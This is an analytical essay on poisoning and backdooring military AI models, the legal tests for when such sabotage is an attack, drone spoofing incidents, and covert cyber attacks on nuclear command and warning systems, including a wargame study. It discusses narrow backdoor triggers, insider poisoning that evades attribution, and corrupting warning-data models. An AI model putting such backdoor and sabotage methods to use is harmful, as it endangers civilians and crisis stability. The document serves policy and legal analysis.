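Conti accepts that the laws of war do not bind such an operation in peacetime, but he would use their principles as guides. Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets, so planners would poison a model that identifies military vehicles but not one that supports civilian services. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so planners would design the fault to appear only in narrowly defined military situations.

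Conti also hopes that poisoning will make a rival distrust its AI. Commanders who suspect their targeting software may hesitate or go back to slower human decisions. But A wants the operation to stay secret, and until B's officers notice that something is wrong, they will trust the corrupted model and act on its mistakes. Once they doubt it, they may become more cautious, but they will also look for the fault and for whoever planted it. If A's aim is to make B more cautious, a rumour of sabotage might do that without any poisoned data.

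Conti treats misfires as both a benefit, because they weaken the enemy, and a risk, because they may destroy the wrong thing. Narrow triggers could reduce the risk, because in the language-model experiments, phrases that resembled a trigger seldom set off the backdoor. But a battlefield trigger would be a vehicle, a pattern or a signal that sensors pick up in bad weather and from odd angles, and American planners could not test it on the enemy's own model.

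Retaliation in kind could hurt the United States badly. Conti calls the country particularly vulnerable because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He imagines American software that misreads terrain, mistakes friendly troops for targets or gives critical supplies too low a priority. He still favours poisoning, partly because he believes rivals are already developing the same methods. American restraint gains little if rivals would use them anyway, but if they are holding back because nobody has openly started, the United States has more to lose than most by going first. Conti gives no evidence that would settle which is true.

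Conti argues that if the enemy keeps using the damaged system, its poorer performance will still help the United States. That may be true for American troops, but people in a town near the front may be worse off if a drone picks the wrong targets. Poisoning also restrains a careful rival more than a reckless one, because only a government that cares about accuracy will withdraw a weapon it no longer trusts.

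### When armies and civilians use the same data

Sam Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, give reason to doubt that planners can corrupt military data without touching civilian data, as Conti's use of distinction assumes. They argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They cite the spread of decision support systems in the American, Russian, Chinese and Israeli forces, and reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

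Some of the data that armies use for targeting comes from civilian sources. Sherman (2026) discusses reports to US Central Command that an adversary, probably Iran, had used commercial location data to track and target American troops. Companies gather such data from phones, often through advertising, and sell it. An army that wanted to mislead the trackers could add large numbers of false locations to the data on sale, but other buyers, such as a city planning its bus routes, would get them too.

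Shared computers create the same difficulty. After strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities in March 2026, ICT4Peace warned that military and civilian targets become harder to tell apart as both kinds of user share cloud systems. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* considers a hypothetical Ukrainian operation to delete data from a Russian company's server. Russian weapons use some of the data, and some belongs to civilians. Deletion is obvious, and civilians with backups can restore their files. If Ukraine altered the data instead, a hospital on the same server might unknowingly keep using false records.

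### Kwik's foreseeability test

If side A's poisoned data causes side B's AI-controlled gun to kill civilians, B fired the gun but A caused the error. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, worries that each side could deny responsibility and neither would take steps to protect civilians. His 2024 paper, *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, proposes a test for deciding when tricking an enemy's AI is itself an attack.

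Whether sabotaging a military AI system counts as an attack matters because the laws of war put their strictest duties on attackers. An attacker must check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A party that only uses a countermeasure, such as smoke or camouflage, must still take constant care to spare civilians, but need not weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. Poisoning a dataset is not violent in itself, but many governments already treat a cyber operation as an attack if those behind it intend or expect violent results, and Kwik applies the same reasoning to AI.

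| What the saboteur wants the system to do | Is the sabotage an attack under Kwik's test? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes |
| Waste its fire, whatever it hits | If the saboteur could reasonably foresee the harm |
| Become less accurate in general | If the saboteur could reasonably foresee the harm |
| Overlook the saboteur's own forces | Usually not |

Kwik analyses an invented case in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. Its enemy, Beta, arranges for a market vendor to give away turtle figurines whose shells carry a pattern that the guns' software mistakes for a rifle. The guns kill dozens of villagers carrying the turtles home. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made such a turtle in 2017, and Google's image classifier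 labelled it a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty. In Kwik's story, Beta wanted the guns to kill civilians, so handing out the turtles was an unlawful attack on civilians and perhaps a war crime.

If Beta instead wanted the guns to use up their ammunition and did not care what they hit, the case depends on what it could foresee. Beta could foresee that handing out the turtles in a crowded market would kill civilians, so this would still be an attack, and Beta would have had to weigh those deaths against the military gain. If it had left the turtles in an empty field, it could have foreseen little besides wasted ammunition. Kwik gives an example of the same aim from the Second World War, when Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted only to draw the bombs away from military targets.

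Beta might instead have poisoned the guns' training data a year earlier to make them quicker to fire, without knowing where Alpha would use them. Kwik discusses a similar system that its owner plans to use a month after the poisoning. He concludes the harm is arguably too uncertain to count as foreseeable.

A backdoor is therefore more likely than general poisoning to count as an attack, because the saboteur has more control over when the fault appears. This is a problem for safety, because a state that plants a vague fault and loses track of it may legally owe civilians less than one that plants a precise fault and keeps control of it, even though the vague fault could easily kill more people. Conti's narrow triggers would make American sabotage less dangerous, but would also make the United States more clearly responsible for any deaths it caused. Kwik's standard limits the reward for carelessness,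 since a saboteur who could reasonably have foreseen the harm cannot escape responsibility by failing to think about it.

Even when Beta is the attacker, Alpha must still monitor its guns and step in if they endanger civilians. Kwik limits this duty to tricks that Alpha could foresee and identify, and a well-made backdoor may be impossible to identify before it activates.

In the air-defence example, A trained B's model to label A's strike aircraft as civilian. Kwik would usually not call this an attack, because it makes B's weapons fire less. It may still be perfidy, the forbidden practice of abusing an enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status. Kwik leans towards thinking that only a person can be deceived in this sense, so fooling a fully automatic battery would not count. The case for perfidy is stronger if an officer reads "civilian" on a screen and holds fire. If the same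 poisoning also made the model mistake an airliner for a bomber, A's responsibility would depend on whether A could have foreseen that mistake, and A could hardly have tested for it.

Kwik's Lieber Institute article leaves open who is responsible when the poisoned software is a decision support system, which only gives bad advice, and an officer in B makes the decision. Lawyers would have to ask whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the advice, and whether A could foresee that the officer would. Research on how people defer to software is relevant to both questions. The more often officers accept such recommendations, the harder it is for A to argue that it did not expect this officer to.

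### Deflecting a weapon or aiming it

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, puts more weight on what the interfering side wants than on what it foresees. In earlier work, which Kwik discusses, he describes a "parry", in which a defender redirects a weapon away from its target without choosing what it hits instead. The defender is not using the weapon as its own, so it does not take on an attacker's duties.

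Boothby returns to the question in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), a short response to Kwik's plans for a larger study. He sees a strong argument that State A becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of State B's missile and uses it to do damage in B. If A only deflects the missile, B remains the violent party. Boothby expects many cases in between to be difficult, and calls his thoughts preliminary.

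Kwik and Boothby largely agree about a defender who cannot know where a deflected missile will land. They disagree about one who can see that deflecting it will send it into a village and does so anyway. Under Kwik's test, the defender must weigh the lives in the village against whatever the missile was going to hit, while Boothby's view does not require this.

Boothby's rule suits a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile. Kwik's is more convincing for corrupted AI, where the saboteur usually has time to plan and the owner often cannot see the fault before it does harm. If the saboteur has no duty to consider civilians, there may be nobody else who can protect them. The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding text published by international experts in 2020, is closer to Boothby's rule. It makes hackers responsible for indiscriminate fire they intend, but if they only foresee it, the manual seems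 to leave an attacker's duties with the weapon's owner. No treaty deals specifically with tricking an enemy's AI.

Boothby also considers a case in which A deflects B's missile and it falls on neighbouring State C. He leaves open whether A, B or both would have broken the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, but says it may matter whether either knew where the missile would go.

### Drones diverted into other countries

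Something close to Boothby's case may have happened in Latvia in 2026, when a Ukrainian drone struck an empty fuel depot there. Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that a Ukrainian official said Russia was spoofing Ukraine's drones so that they hit the Baltic states instead of targets in Russia. The strike led to a resignation in Latvia, which had neither launched the drone nor diverted it. CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* covers two other drones, one that Latvia said had entered its airspace as a "result of Russian electronic warfare" and one that landed in Moldova.

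The incursions continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November. NATO scrambled jets, and the authorities in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia briefly told people to take shelter. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that another drone crossed into Latvia on 27 November. Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without revealing where the other drone had come from.

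The public evidence that Russia diverted these drones is mostly statements from officials who are not neutral. Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia when a Ukrainian drone damages a friendly country, and Latvia has little wish to blame Ukraine. Drones can also go astray because of a fault or a navigation error.

Electronic interference also works differently from corrupting a model. Jamming drowns a drone's navigation or control signal in noise, while spoofing sends the drone a false one. Neither damages the drone's software, which can work normally again once it receives a true signal. The interference is limited to the transmitter's range, and nearby receivers can often detect it. When a model is poisoned, the fault is in every copy its owner uses until someone finds and repairs it. The Baltic incidents are therefore no guide to how often poisoned AI would misfire. They are better evidence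 of what happens when a weapon misses its target in one country and lands in another, where the government may have to respond before it knows the cause.

Planners may underestimate that danger. At the workshop behind Kunertova's report, participants responding to a hypothetical AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missile strikes, cyber operations or directed-energy weapons. Jamming may push a drone off course and bring it down across a border, even though it looks restrained to the side that uses it.

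On Boothby's reasoning, Russia would be responsible for the strike on the fuel depot if it steered the drone there, but Ukraine would remain the violent party if Russia only pushed the drone off course. On Kwik's reasoning, Russia could also be responsible for a diversion if it could foresee the result, which becomes easier to argue each time a diverted drone reaches Latvia. Investigators applying either test would need to know what signal the drone received and what the Russian operators intended or expected. They can learn who built a drone from its wreckage much more easily than they can learn either of those things.

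A poisoned model would leave investigators with less evidence. The weapon and the software would belong to the sabotaged state, which would also have given the order to fire. Conti says poisoning by a well-placed insider is nearly impossible to attribute, and he counts this as an advantage. If he is right, the state that planted the fault is unlikely to answer for the deaths, whichever legal test applies.

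## How secret attacks on nuclear command systems undermine deterrence

A secret fault in a nuclear command system can do harm during a crisis, before anyone fires a weapon, unlike a poisoned targeting model, which does its harm when someone fires. Each government decides how hard to press its rival by estimating what that rival could do in a war. If only one side knows about the fault, the other side's estimate will be wrong.

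### What a nuclear command system has to do

A nuclear command system needs satellites and radars to detect an attack, and communications that can connect political leaders to missile crews, bombers and submarines even after the first warheads have landed. It also needs codes, locks and drills to stop anyone from using a weapon without a valid order. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) calls this the "always-never" requirement, meaning that the weapons must always work when a legitimate authority gives the order and never otherwise. Each half makes the other harder to meet. Crews that can launch at a moment's notice are more likely to launch by mistake, while heavy safeguards give an enemy more time to destroy the weapons or cut them off.

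Nuclear warning systems have failed without enemy interference. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, cite a declassified American military history of false launch warnings at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The causes included faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape that someone had loaded into the live system. NORAD's staff caught the errors, but Gartzke and Lindsay infer that an intruder could, at least in principle, cause similar ones on purpose.

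AI is entering nuclear command systems mainly through the data that feeds them. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026), for most of the nuclear age a few satellites watched for missile launches and rarely did anything else. The United States and other digitally advanced states now collect data from many kinds of sensor in large processing centres, where machine learning software sorts it for both conventional commanders and nuclear warning. The software can still provide usable information when some sensors fail, but an attacker who corrupts the software could change what a president hears about an attack without gaining access to any weapon.

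### Why the saboteur has to keep quiet

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear deterrence works by showing strength. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases. This did them little harm, because knowing about a missile does not help a country stop it. It also let both superpowers work out roughly how destructive a war would be, which made them more willing to bargain.

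An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to get into or disrupt a computer system, and it loses its value when the victim learns of it. The Stuxnet malware took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A vague threat to use an exploit sounds like a bluff, while a threat detailed enough to convince the victim also helps the victim's engineers find the flaw.

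An attacker that has secretly compromised a rival's nuclear command system has an advantage that could help it win a war, but it cannot use that advantage to avoid one. It would lose the advantage by revealing the flaw, because the victim cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw unrepaired. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. They compare it to Pearl Harbor: Japan could not have used its planned attack as a threat, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet.

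### A crisis in which both sides stand firm

In a hypothetical dispute, states A and B both claim a strait, and A has hidden malware in the network that carries B's launch orders. B believes that its retaliation against an attack by A would succeed nine times in ten, but A knows that it would succeed only two times in ten. To work out what each side does, we can say that A values its cities at 100 and the strait at 30. These figures are invented and leave out everything else that would matter in a war.

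A's expected loss from attacking is the chance of retaliation multiplied by 100. B calculates this loss as 90, which no sensible government would accept for a gain of 30, so B concludes that A is bluffing and stands firm. A calculates the loss as only 20, so it prefers war to backing down and stands firm too. Each side then raises the pressure, perhaps by putting bombers on alert, and sees the other's confidence as recklessness, though neither has made an error in reasoning. An ally of B may also take bigger risks because it counts on B's protection.

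The crisis would be easier to settle if both sides agreed on the odds. A would give way if both put them at nine in ten, and B would look for a compromise if both put them at two in ten, because it would realise that A's threat was real and that a war would destroy it. A could prove the true figure to B by showing it the malware. B might then be willing to make a deal, but only until its engineers had removed the malware. The odds would then return to nine in ten and B could take back its concessions, so A keeps the malware secret. Lindsay adds that an exploit may stop working once fighting begins, as the victim's systems change, which gives A a reason to act fast.

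The argument is weaker when less is at stake. By the same arithmetic, if the strait were worth only 10 to A, a two-in-ten chance of losing its cities would still deter it. Most governments would probably give up most disputes at those odds. Hidden sabotage therefore matters most when the stakes are very high, or when the rival's arsenal is so small that the attacker hopes to destroy nearly all of it. Gartzke and Lindsay see the greatest danger in unequal pairs such as the United States and North Korea, and they judge that this sabotage adds only slightly to a very small risk of nuclear war.

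A's figure of two in ten is also only an estimate. If the real chance of retaliation were five in ten, A's expected loss would be 50, and A would start a war it would have avoided had it known the real chance. Lindsay lists this kind of overconfidence among the ways a cyber operation could lead to nuclear war.

Gartzke and Lindsay also work out what happens if B finds an intrusion, or wrongly thinks it has found one.

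| What B believes | B's system is sound | A has penetrated B's system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| There is an intrusion that B cannot repair in time | A can bluff B into concessions, or B may use its weapons for fear of losing them | A can force concessions, or B may use its weapons for fear of losing them |
| There was an intrusion and B has repaired it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

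Most earlier writers had worried that a frightened government would fire first. Gartzke and Lindsay consider undetected penetration of nuclear command systems more dangerous, because the target government has no reason to be careful.

### CANOPY WING

The Cold War offers one possible example of such a plan. CANOPY WING was an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay reproduce a list of its methods from a 2014 article by Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer:

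- short-circuiting communications and weapons with microscopic carbon fibres and chemical weapons
- blocking communications electronically just before an attack, so that the Soviet Union could not strike back
- destroying command centres at once, with precision weapons for the hardened bunkers
- using computer-simulated voices to override real orders and substitute false ones, both from ground stations to aircraft and from regional command centres to Soviet submarines
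- causing radio interference with the transmitters of Radio Free Europe, Radio Liberty, Voice of America and the US armed forces

An East German intelligence officer reportedly obtained the classified documents, "allegedly from a NATO source". Lindsay quotes Warsaw Pact officials as saying the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

The evidence is thin. The account comes from the East German side, and Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, still describe the programme as alleged. Historians have few records to check it against because, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, most files of East Germany's foreign intelligence service were destroyed just before German unification. Gartzke and Lindsay concede that the details are sketchy but find them consistent with other American programmes for counterforce, meaning attacks to destroy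 or disable an opponent's nuclear forces. The evidence also does not show that the faked voices would have fooled a Soviet submarine crew.

If the list is genuine, it suggests preparation for a first strike. Jamming alone would have gained the United States little, because Soviet commanders would have restored their communications and expected an attack. It would also have revealed the methods used. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore conclude that CANOPY WING was probably meant to be used once, together with a strike on the Soviet forces.

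The leak did not lead to war. Green and Long say that the Soviet Union may have repaired the weaknesses in its strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s, which would fit the claim that an exploit is of little use after discovery. But the documents would also have confirmed an existing Soviet fear of a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB had run an operation called RYaN since 1981 to detect preparations for one, and the fear had other sources too, including American Pershing II missiles that could reach Soviet command posts within minutes.

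### When states reveal what they can do

Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long suggest that officials ask how hard a capability would be to replace and how easily the rival could counter it. CANOPY WING was unusual and seemed easy to counter, so the United States had good reason to hide it. But in 1983, to expose Soviet lies about the shooting down of a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic. Its ability to intercept such traffic was useful but not unique, and changing the codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long extend the argument to long peacetime rivalries and find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it is easier to replace and harder to counter.

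A state can also reveal that a capability works while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective, while feeding it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise argues that governments can advertise their capabilities without giving away the technical details.

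A secret capability is harder to demonstrate without losing it when the target is a nuclear command system. A government can fly a stealth aircraft past a radar and leave the radar's owner puzzled, but if it shuts down part of a nuclear network, the network's owner will replace the equipment whether or not anyone understands the fault.

A backdoor in an AI warning model might be an exception. A could disclose the sabotage and keep some of its advantage, because B's engineers could know that the model was poisoned and still fail to find the trigger. Gartzke and Lindsay think that if a victim cannot remove an exploit in time, the attacker could briefly use it to force concessions. B could still switch the model off, but if A offered no proof, B would have to decide whether to give up a model that might be sound.

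Secrecy can also mislead the saboteur's own government. Holmes points out that forces cannot practise properly with a weapon they keep completely hidden, so it may work badly or not at all. Green and Long describe classified American wargames in which players had to take secret capabilities on trust, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". A president who is told in a crisis that B's retaliation will probably fail may have nobody present who knows enough to question that claim.

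### When conventional and nuclear forces share a network

James Acton, an expert on nuclear security, warns that a conventional war could damage nuclear command systems even if neither side targeted nuclear forces. States increasingly use the same satellites, radars and communication links for conventional and nuclear operations, which he calls entanglement. In a 2018 article that Schneider quotes, Acton argues that both sides in a war between the United States and China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack these shared systems to win the conventional fight. As the war went on, the nuclear command systems of one side or both could badly deteriorate.

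Suppose B's early-warning satellites also help its air defences track conventional missiles. A hacks the satellites' ground station so that its own conventional missiles get through. A's commanders regard this as a limited operation, but B's leaders see their nuclear warning system fail in the middle of a war. Lindsay writes that B's leaders might conclude that A is preparing a nuclear attack, that they may soon be unable to use their own nuclear weapons, or that they are losing the chance to destroy A's. Any of these conclusions could persuade them to fire. Specialists call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict grows because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended.

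Acton stresses that Chinese or Russian attacks on American networks could also cause escalation, a possibility he says scholars have barely considered since the Cold War.

Even spying can undermine deterrence, because the victim cannot easily tell it from sabotage. Lindsay describes an intruder who enters a command network solely to confirm that the rival's deterrent works, which would normally be reassuring. If the rival finds the malware in peacetime, the discovery may only sour relations, but in a crisis the rival may assume the worst.

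Acton and *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* describe different failures. In the hidden case, B is too confident because it does not know anything is wrong, whereas in the entangled case it knows something is wrong and may be too frightened. This makes simple remedies difficult. Better intrusion detection, for example, would help B avoid false confidence, but it would also produce more alarming discoveries during a conventional war.

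### Schneider's argument about network structure

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks researchers have disagreed about these dangers partly because they ignored how the networks are built. She treats a command system as a set of nodes, such as sensors, command posts and weapons, with links between them. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them can lose quite a few nodes before messages stop getting through. A network that depends on a few large hubs is faster and easier to control, but losing one or two hubs can bring it down.

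She combines this with entanglement to predict which route to nuclear use each kind of network makes most likely.

| Network | Nuclear and conventional parts separate | Nuclear and conventional parts shared |
|---|---|---|
| A few large hubs with few links | Deliberate use | Inadvertent escalation |
| Many small nodes with many links | Most resistant to attack, but least efficient and most expensive | Accidental use |

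Deliberate use is most likely when an attacker is confident that it can disable the rival's forces. Separate networks with a few hubs encourage this confidence, because the attacker knows what it is hitting and what will fail. In such a network, A could plausibly reduce B's chance of retaliating from nine in ten to two in ten. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, they become tempting targets in a conventional war, which is the case Acton describes. In a large, tangled network, no single attack does much damage, but neither side can predict an attack's effects, so accidents become more likely.

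Real command systems have both resilient and fragile parts. Schneider finds that modern warning networks have so many sensors that an attack on one achieves little, but the centres that process their data are large, few and shared. Since the Cold War, weapons networks have come to rely on fewer, more expensive aircraft, submarines and missiles, which often serve both nuclear and conventional missions. The posts from which leaders give orders are the most fragile part, because governments keep them few to prevent a rogue officer from starting a war.

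Schneider thinks an attack on those posts would create the strongest incentive for deliberate nuclear use but would be the least likely to succeed. Weighing likelihood along with harm, she concludes that attacks exploiting trust in data are the most dangerous. An intruder can insert false information without shutting anything down, and attackers are getting better at using radio signals to reach networks without a physical connection. She mentions deepfakes, a modern equivalent of CANOPY WING's simulated voices, as one kind of false information an attacker might insert.

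Schneider expects leaders who fear interference to put forces on alert and turn to predelegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Those commanders would then have less time and less information, and a small manipulation that would be harmless in peacetime could lead one of them to use a weapon by mistake.

The argument explains well why two countries could face different risks from the same exploit. It is less reliable for ranking those risks, because Schneider reasons from network theory and public descriptions, and outsiders cannot count the links in a working nuclear network. It is also uncertain whether distrust would lead to nuclear use. Schneider notes that people have so far reacted to nuclear false alarms with great caution, especially when they suspected a cyber fault, so an officer who distrusts the screen may well decide to wait.

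### AI that filters warning data

Schneider's argument about the processing centres is the most relevant to AI. She considers their algorithms particularly open to manipulation, and warns that even minor interference may lead operators who do not understand the software to distrust all its output.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what officers already expect. Take a model that catches nearly every real attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* is the chance of a false alarm, then the chance that an alarm is real is about

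*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Some invented figures show the effect.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, sound model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Crisis, sound model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Crisis, corrupted model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 9% |

Officers are right to assume that an alarm is a mistake on an ordinary day, but in a crisis they are right to take it seriously, provided the model is sound. If someone has corrupted the model without their knowledge, they will be 99 per cent sure that an attack is real when the probability is only 9 per cent.

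A saboteur would be more likely to train a rival's missile-detection model to overlook the saboteur's own missiles than to raise a false alarm, which it would hardly want. But it could not be sure of causing only the fault it intended, and the model might also start to report missiles where there are none.

Suppressing alarms is also dangerous because a government that distrusts its warning system is no longer reassured when the system reports nothing. If B's model misses one attack in a thousand, the absence of an alarm during the crisis in the table means that the chance of an attack under way is about 1 in 100,000. If B's officers come to suspect that the model would miss half of all attacks, they would put the chance at about 1 in 200, which is 500 times higher, even though nothing has happened in the outside world. This kind of pressure leads to alerts and predelegation, and a mere rumour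 of sabotage could produce it.

Extra sensors help only if their data reaches officers by separate routes. Schneider points out that software can compare many sensors and discard a false reading from one. Corrupt software cannot do this. A radar and a satellite that feed the same model may both appear to confirm its mistake, as the software's figures did for the bus depot.

People can corrupt warning data without hacking anything. Schaefer and colleagues write that the Soviet warning program RYaN required KGB officers abroad to report alarming signs even when they did not believe them. The reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. By 1986 the catalogue listed 292 signs, and Soviet plans to process the information by computer had run into trouble. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, urged constant checks on whether developments really amounted to a crisis. A model trained on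 such reports would learn their exaggeration.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

Breaking into a nuclear command system is very hard. Lindsay says that an attacker would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the rival's equipment, rehearsals, and a good idea of how the rival's staff would cope when something failed. Stuxnet took long preparation even though its target was a uranium plant, not a working arsenal. Schneider writes that to reach a command post, an attacker would have to tap cables on the rival's soil or intercept encrypted transmissions from within range. If the equipment varies, the attacker also has to build a separate exploit for each type. Old equipment can also make an attack harder, and Russia reportedly still used punch cards in part of its system in the early 2000s.

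Lindsay made that assessment in 2019. AI has since made some kinds of hacking easier, though it does not give attackers access to a buried cable. Isolation is also less complete when a command system uses AI, because a model trained elsewhere, on data from many sources, could bring a fault into the closed network. Backup systems also have drawbacks. They give staff more information to reconcile, and they complicate the network, which by Schneider's reasoning makes accidents more likely.

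A target that discovers its weakness may also become more cautious. Gartzke and Lindsay argue this against writers who assume that a government with a failing command system will fire its missiles before it loses them. A government that learns its odds of success are two in ten, not nine in ten, has good reason to settle. It is less clear that leaders would settle if they knew only that something was wrong, since they might imagine odds worse than the real ones or believe they had only a few hours left to act.

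The record of cyber operations is also reassuring. Schneider reviews studies of large numbers of incidents, hacking during conventional wars, wargames and public opinion. None found that cyber operations were linked to more violent crises, and in some cases they seemed to calm matters. Researchers have offered several explanations: most operations do little physical damage, they are poorly suited to coercion, and they arouse less anger than open attacks.

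This evidence weighs heavily against the idea that any serious hack could start a war, but less against Gartzke and Lindsay, who agree that cyber operations are usually a minor instrument and make an exception only for nuclear crises. The real incidents are largely espionage, disruption and support for conventional forces, so they offer little evidence of what leaders would do if they discovered a rival inside their nuclear command system during a crisis. Researchers have had to study that with wargames, including one with 580 players. Gartzke and Lindsay also doubt that an agreement to leave command systems alone would solve the problem, because it would be hard to verify.

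## How decision-makers behave when command systems can be attacked

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame in which 580 players, divided into 115 teams, governed an imaginary nuclear power whose neighbour had seized part of its territory. The researchers varied whether a team could attack the neighbour's nuclear command system and whether the neighbour could attack the team's own. Teams that could attack took more risks. Teams that were only vulnerable mostly held back, but some planned to delegate the launch decision to junior commanders or machines.

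### The game and its results

The researchers ran the game from May 2018 to May 2020 at military colleges, universities and an American nuclear weapons laboratory, at events in Thailand, Norway and Argentina, and once online. Four to six players formed a cabinet with a head of state, ministers and advisers. Their country and its neighbour were equally strong and both had nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region, sent in security forces and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

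For each crisis, a team wrote a plan and chose actions from a list of sixteen, from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Each player then explained the choices in a survey. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. They told teams with an exploit that it was highly likely to work and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told teams with a vulnerability, in nearly the same words, that the neighbour held such an exploit against them, and added that it was unclear how to repair the flaw.

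| What the team had | Teams in first / second crisis | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyberattack on rival's nuclear command, second crisis | Nuclear weapons used, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 27 / 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 / 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 30 / 23 | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups without an exploit combined | 0% |
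| Neither | 28 / 24 | 28% | As above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and some sessions covered only that crisis. In the second crisis, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 81 per cent of all teams. The rate among teams without an exploit must therefore have been a little over 70 per cent. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely of the four groups to go on alert.

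The article reports no significance tests, but the group sizes allow a rough check. The percentages imply that about eight teams used nuclear weapons, all among the 50 with an exploit and none among the 47 without. If the exploit had made no difference, all eight would have been in the exploit group by chance about once in 270 times. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about three times in ten. The difference in alerts during the first crisis could also easily be due to chance.

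### Why teams with an exploit took more risks

The most common reason players gave for using the exploit was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered it less escalatory than other options, because it was covert and caused no visible destruction. Yet their plans often combined it with visible attacks. Schneider and colleagues found 43 written plans for the second crisis that described counterforce, meaning attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack on those forces, and only four left it out. One team that had only an exploit planned to disable the neighbour's command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

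These plans fit the theory that the owner of a hidden exploit is tempted to act before it stops working. Disabling a command system for a few hours achieves little by itself because the weapons are still there when the system comes back, so a team that wanted a lasting gain had to destroy them before then. The researchers think many teams went on nuclear alert because they expected retaliation for such an attack. If so, the alerts were part of a plan to attack, though the neighbour might have seen them as preparation for a nuclear strike.

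The players were also more confident than their briefing justified. The researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability with the same uncertainties, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the neighbour's. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, even though they had just learned that they could not locate it. Among teams with no exploit, nearly a third included one in their plans for the second crisis, and many made it central, although the game materials gave them no reason to think their country had one.

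Some teams with an exploit didn't use it because they feared nuclear retaliation or wanted to save it for later. One kept the neighbour's command intact "to avoid unintended effects". In the first crisis, when the stakes were low, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the rate among teams that were also vulnerable. By the second crisis, the vulnerable teams were using it at least as often as the teams with only an exploit. One vulnerable team reasoned that the neighbour had probably compromised its command system, so it should attack the neighbour's to buy time.

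That team's reasoning complicates the finding that vulnerability produces restraint. Fear led the team to attack a nuclear command system, though not to use nuclear weapons. A real neighbour might well have taken the attack for the start of a first strike.

### Restraint, predelegation and automatic launch

Where teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team wrote in its plan that fear of the vulnerability was a reason to use them. These results are evidence against the common prediction that a government will fire its weapons before it loses control of them.

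Some players held back because they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and one head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use the arsenal. Others doubted that their weapons would work. "We didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit," one wrote. A government that holds back for this reason may change its mind once its engineers report that they have fixed the flaw.

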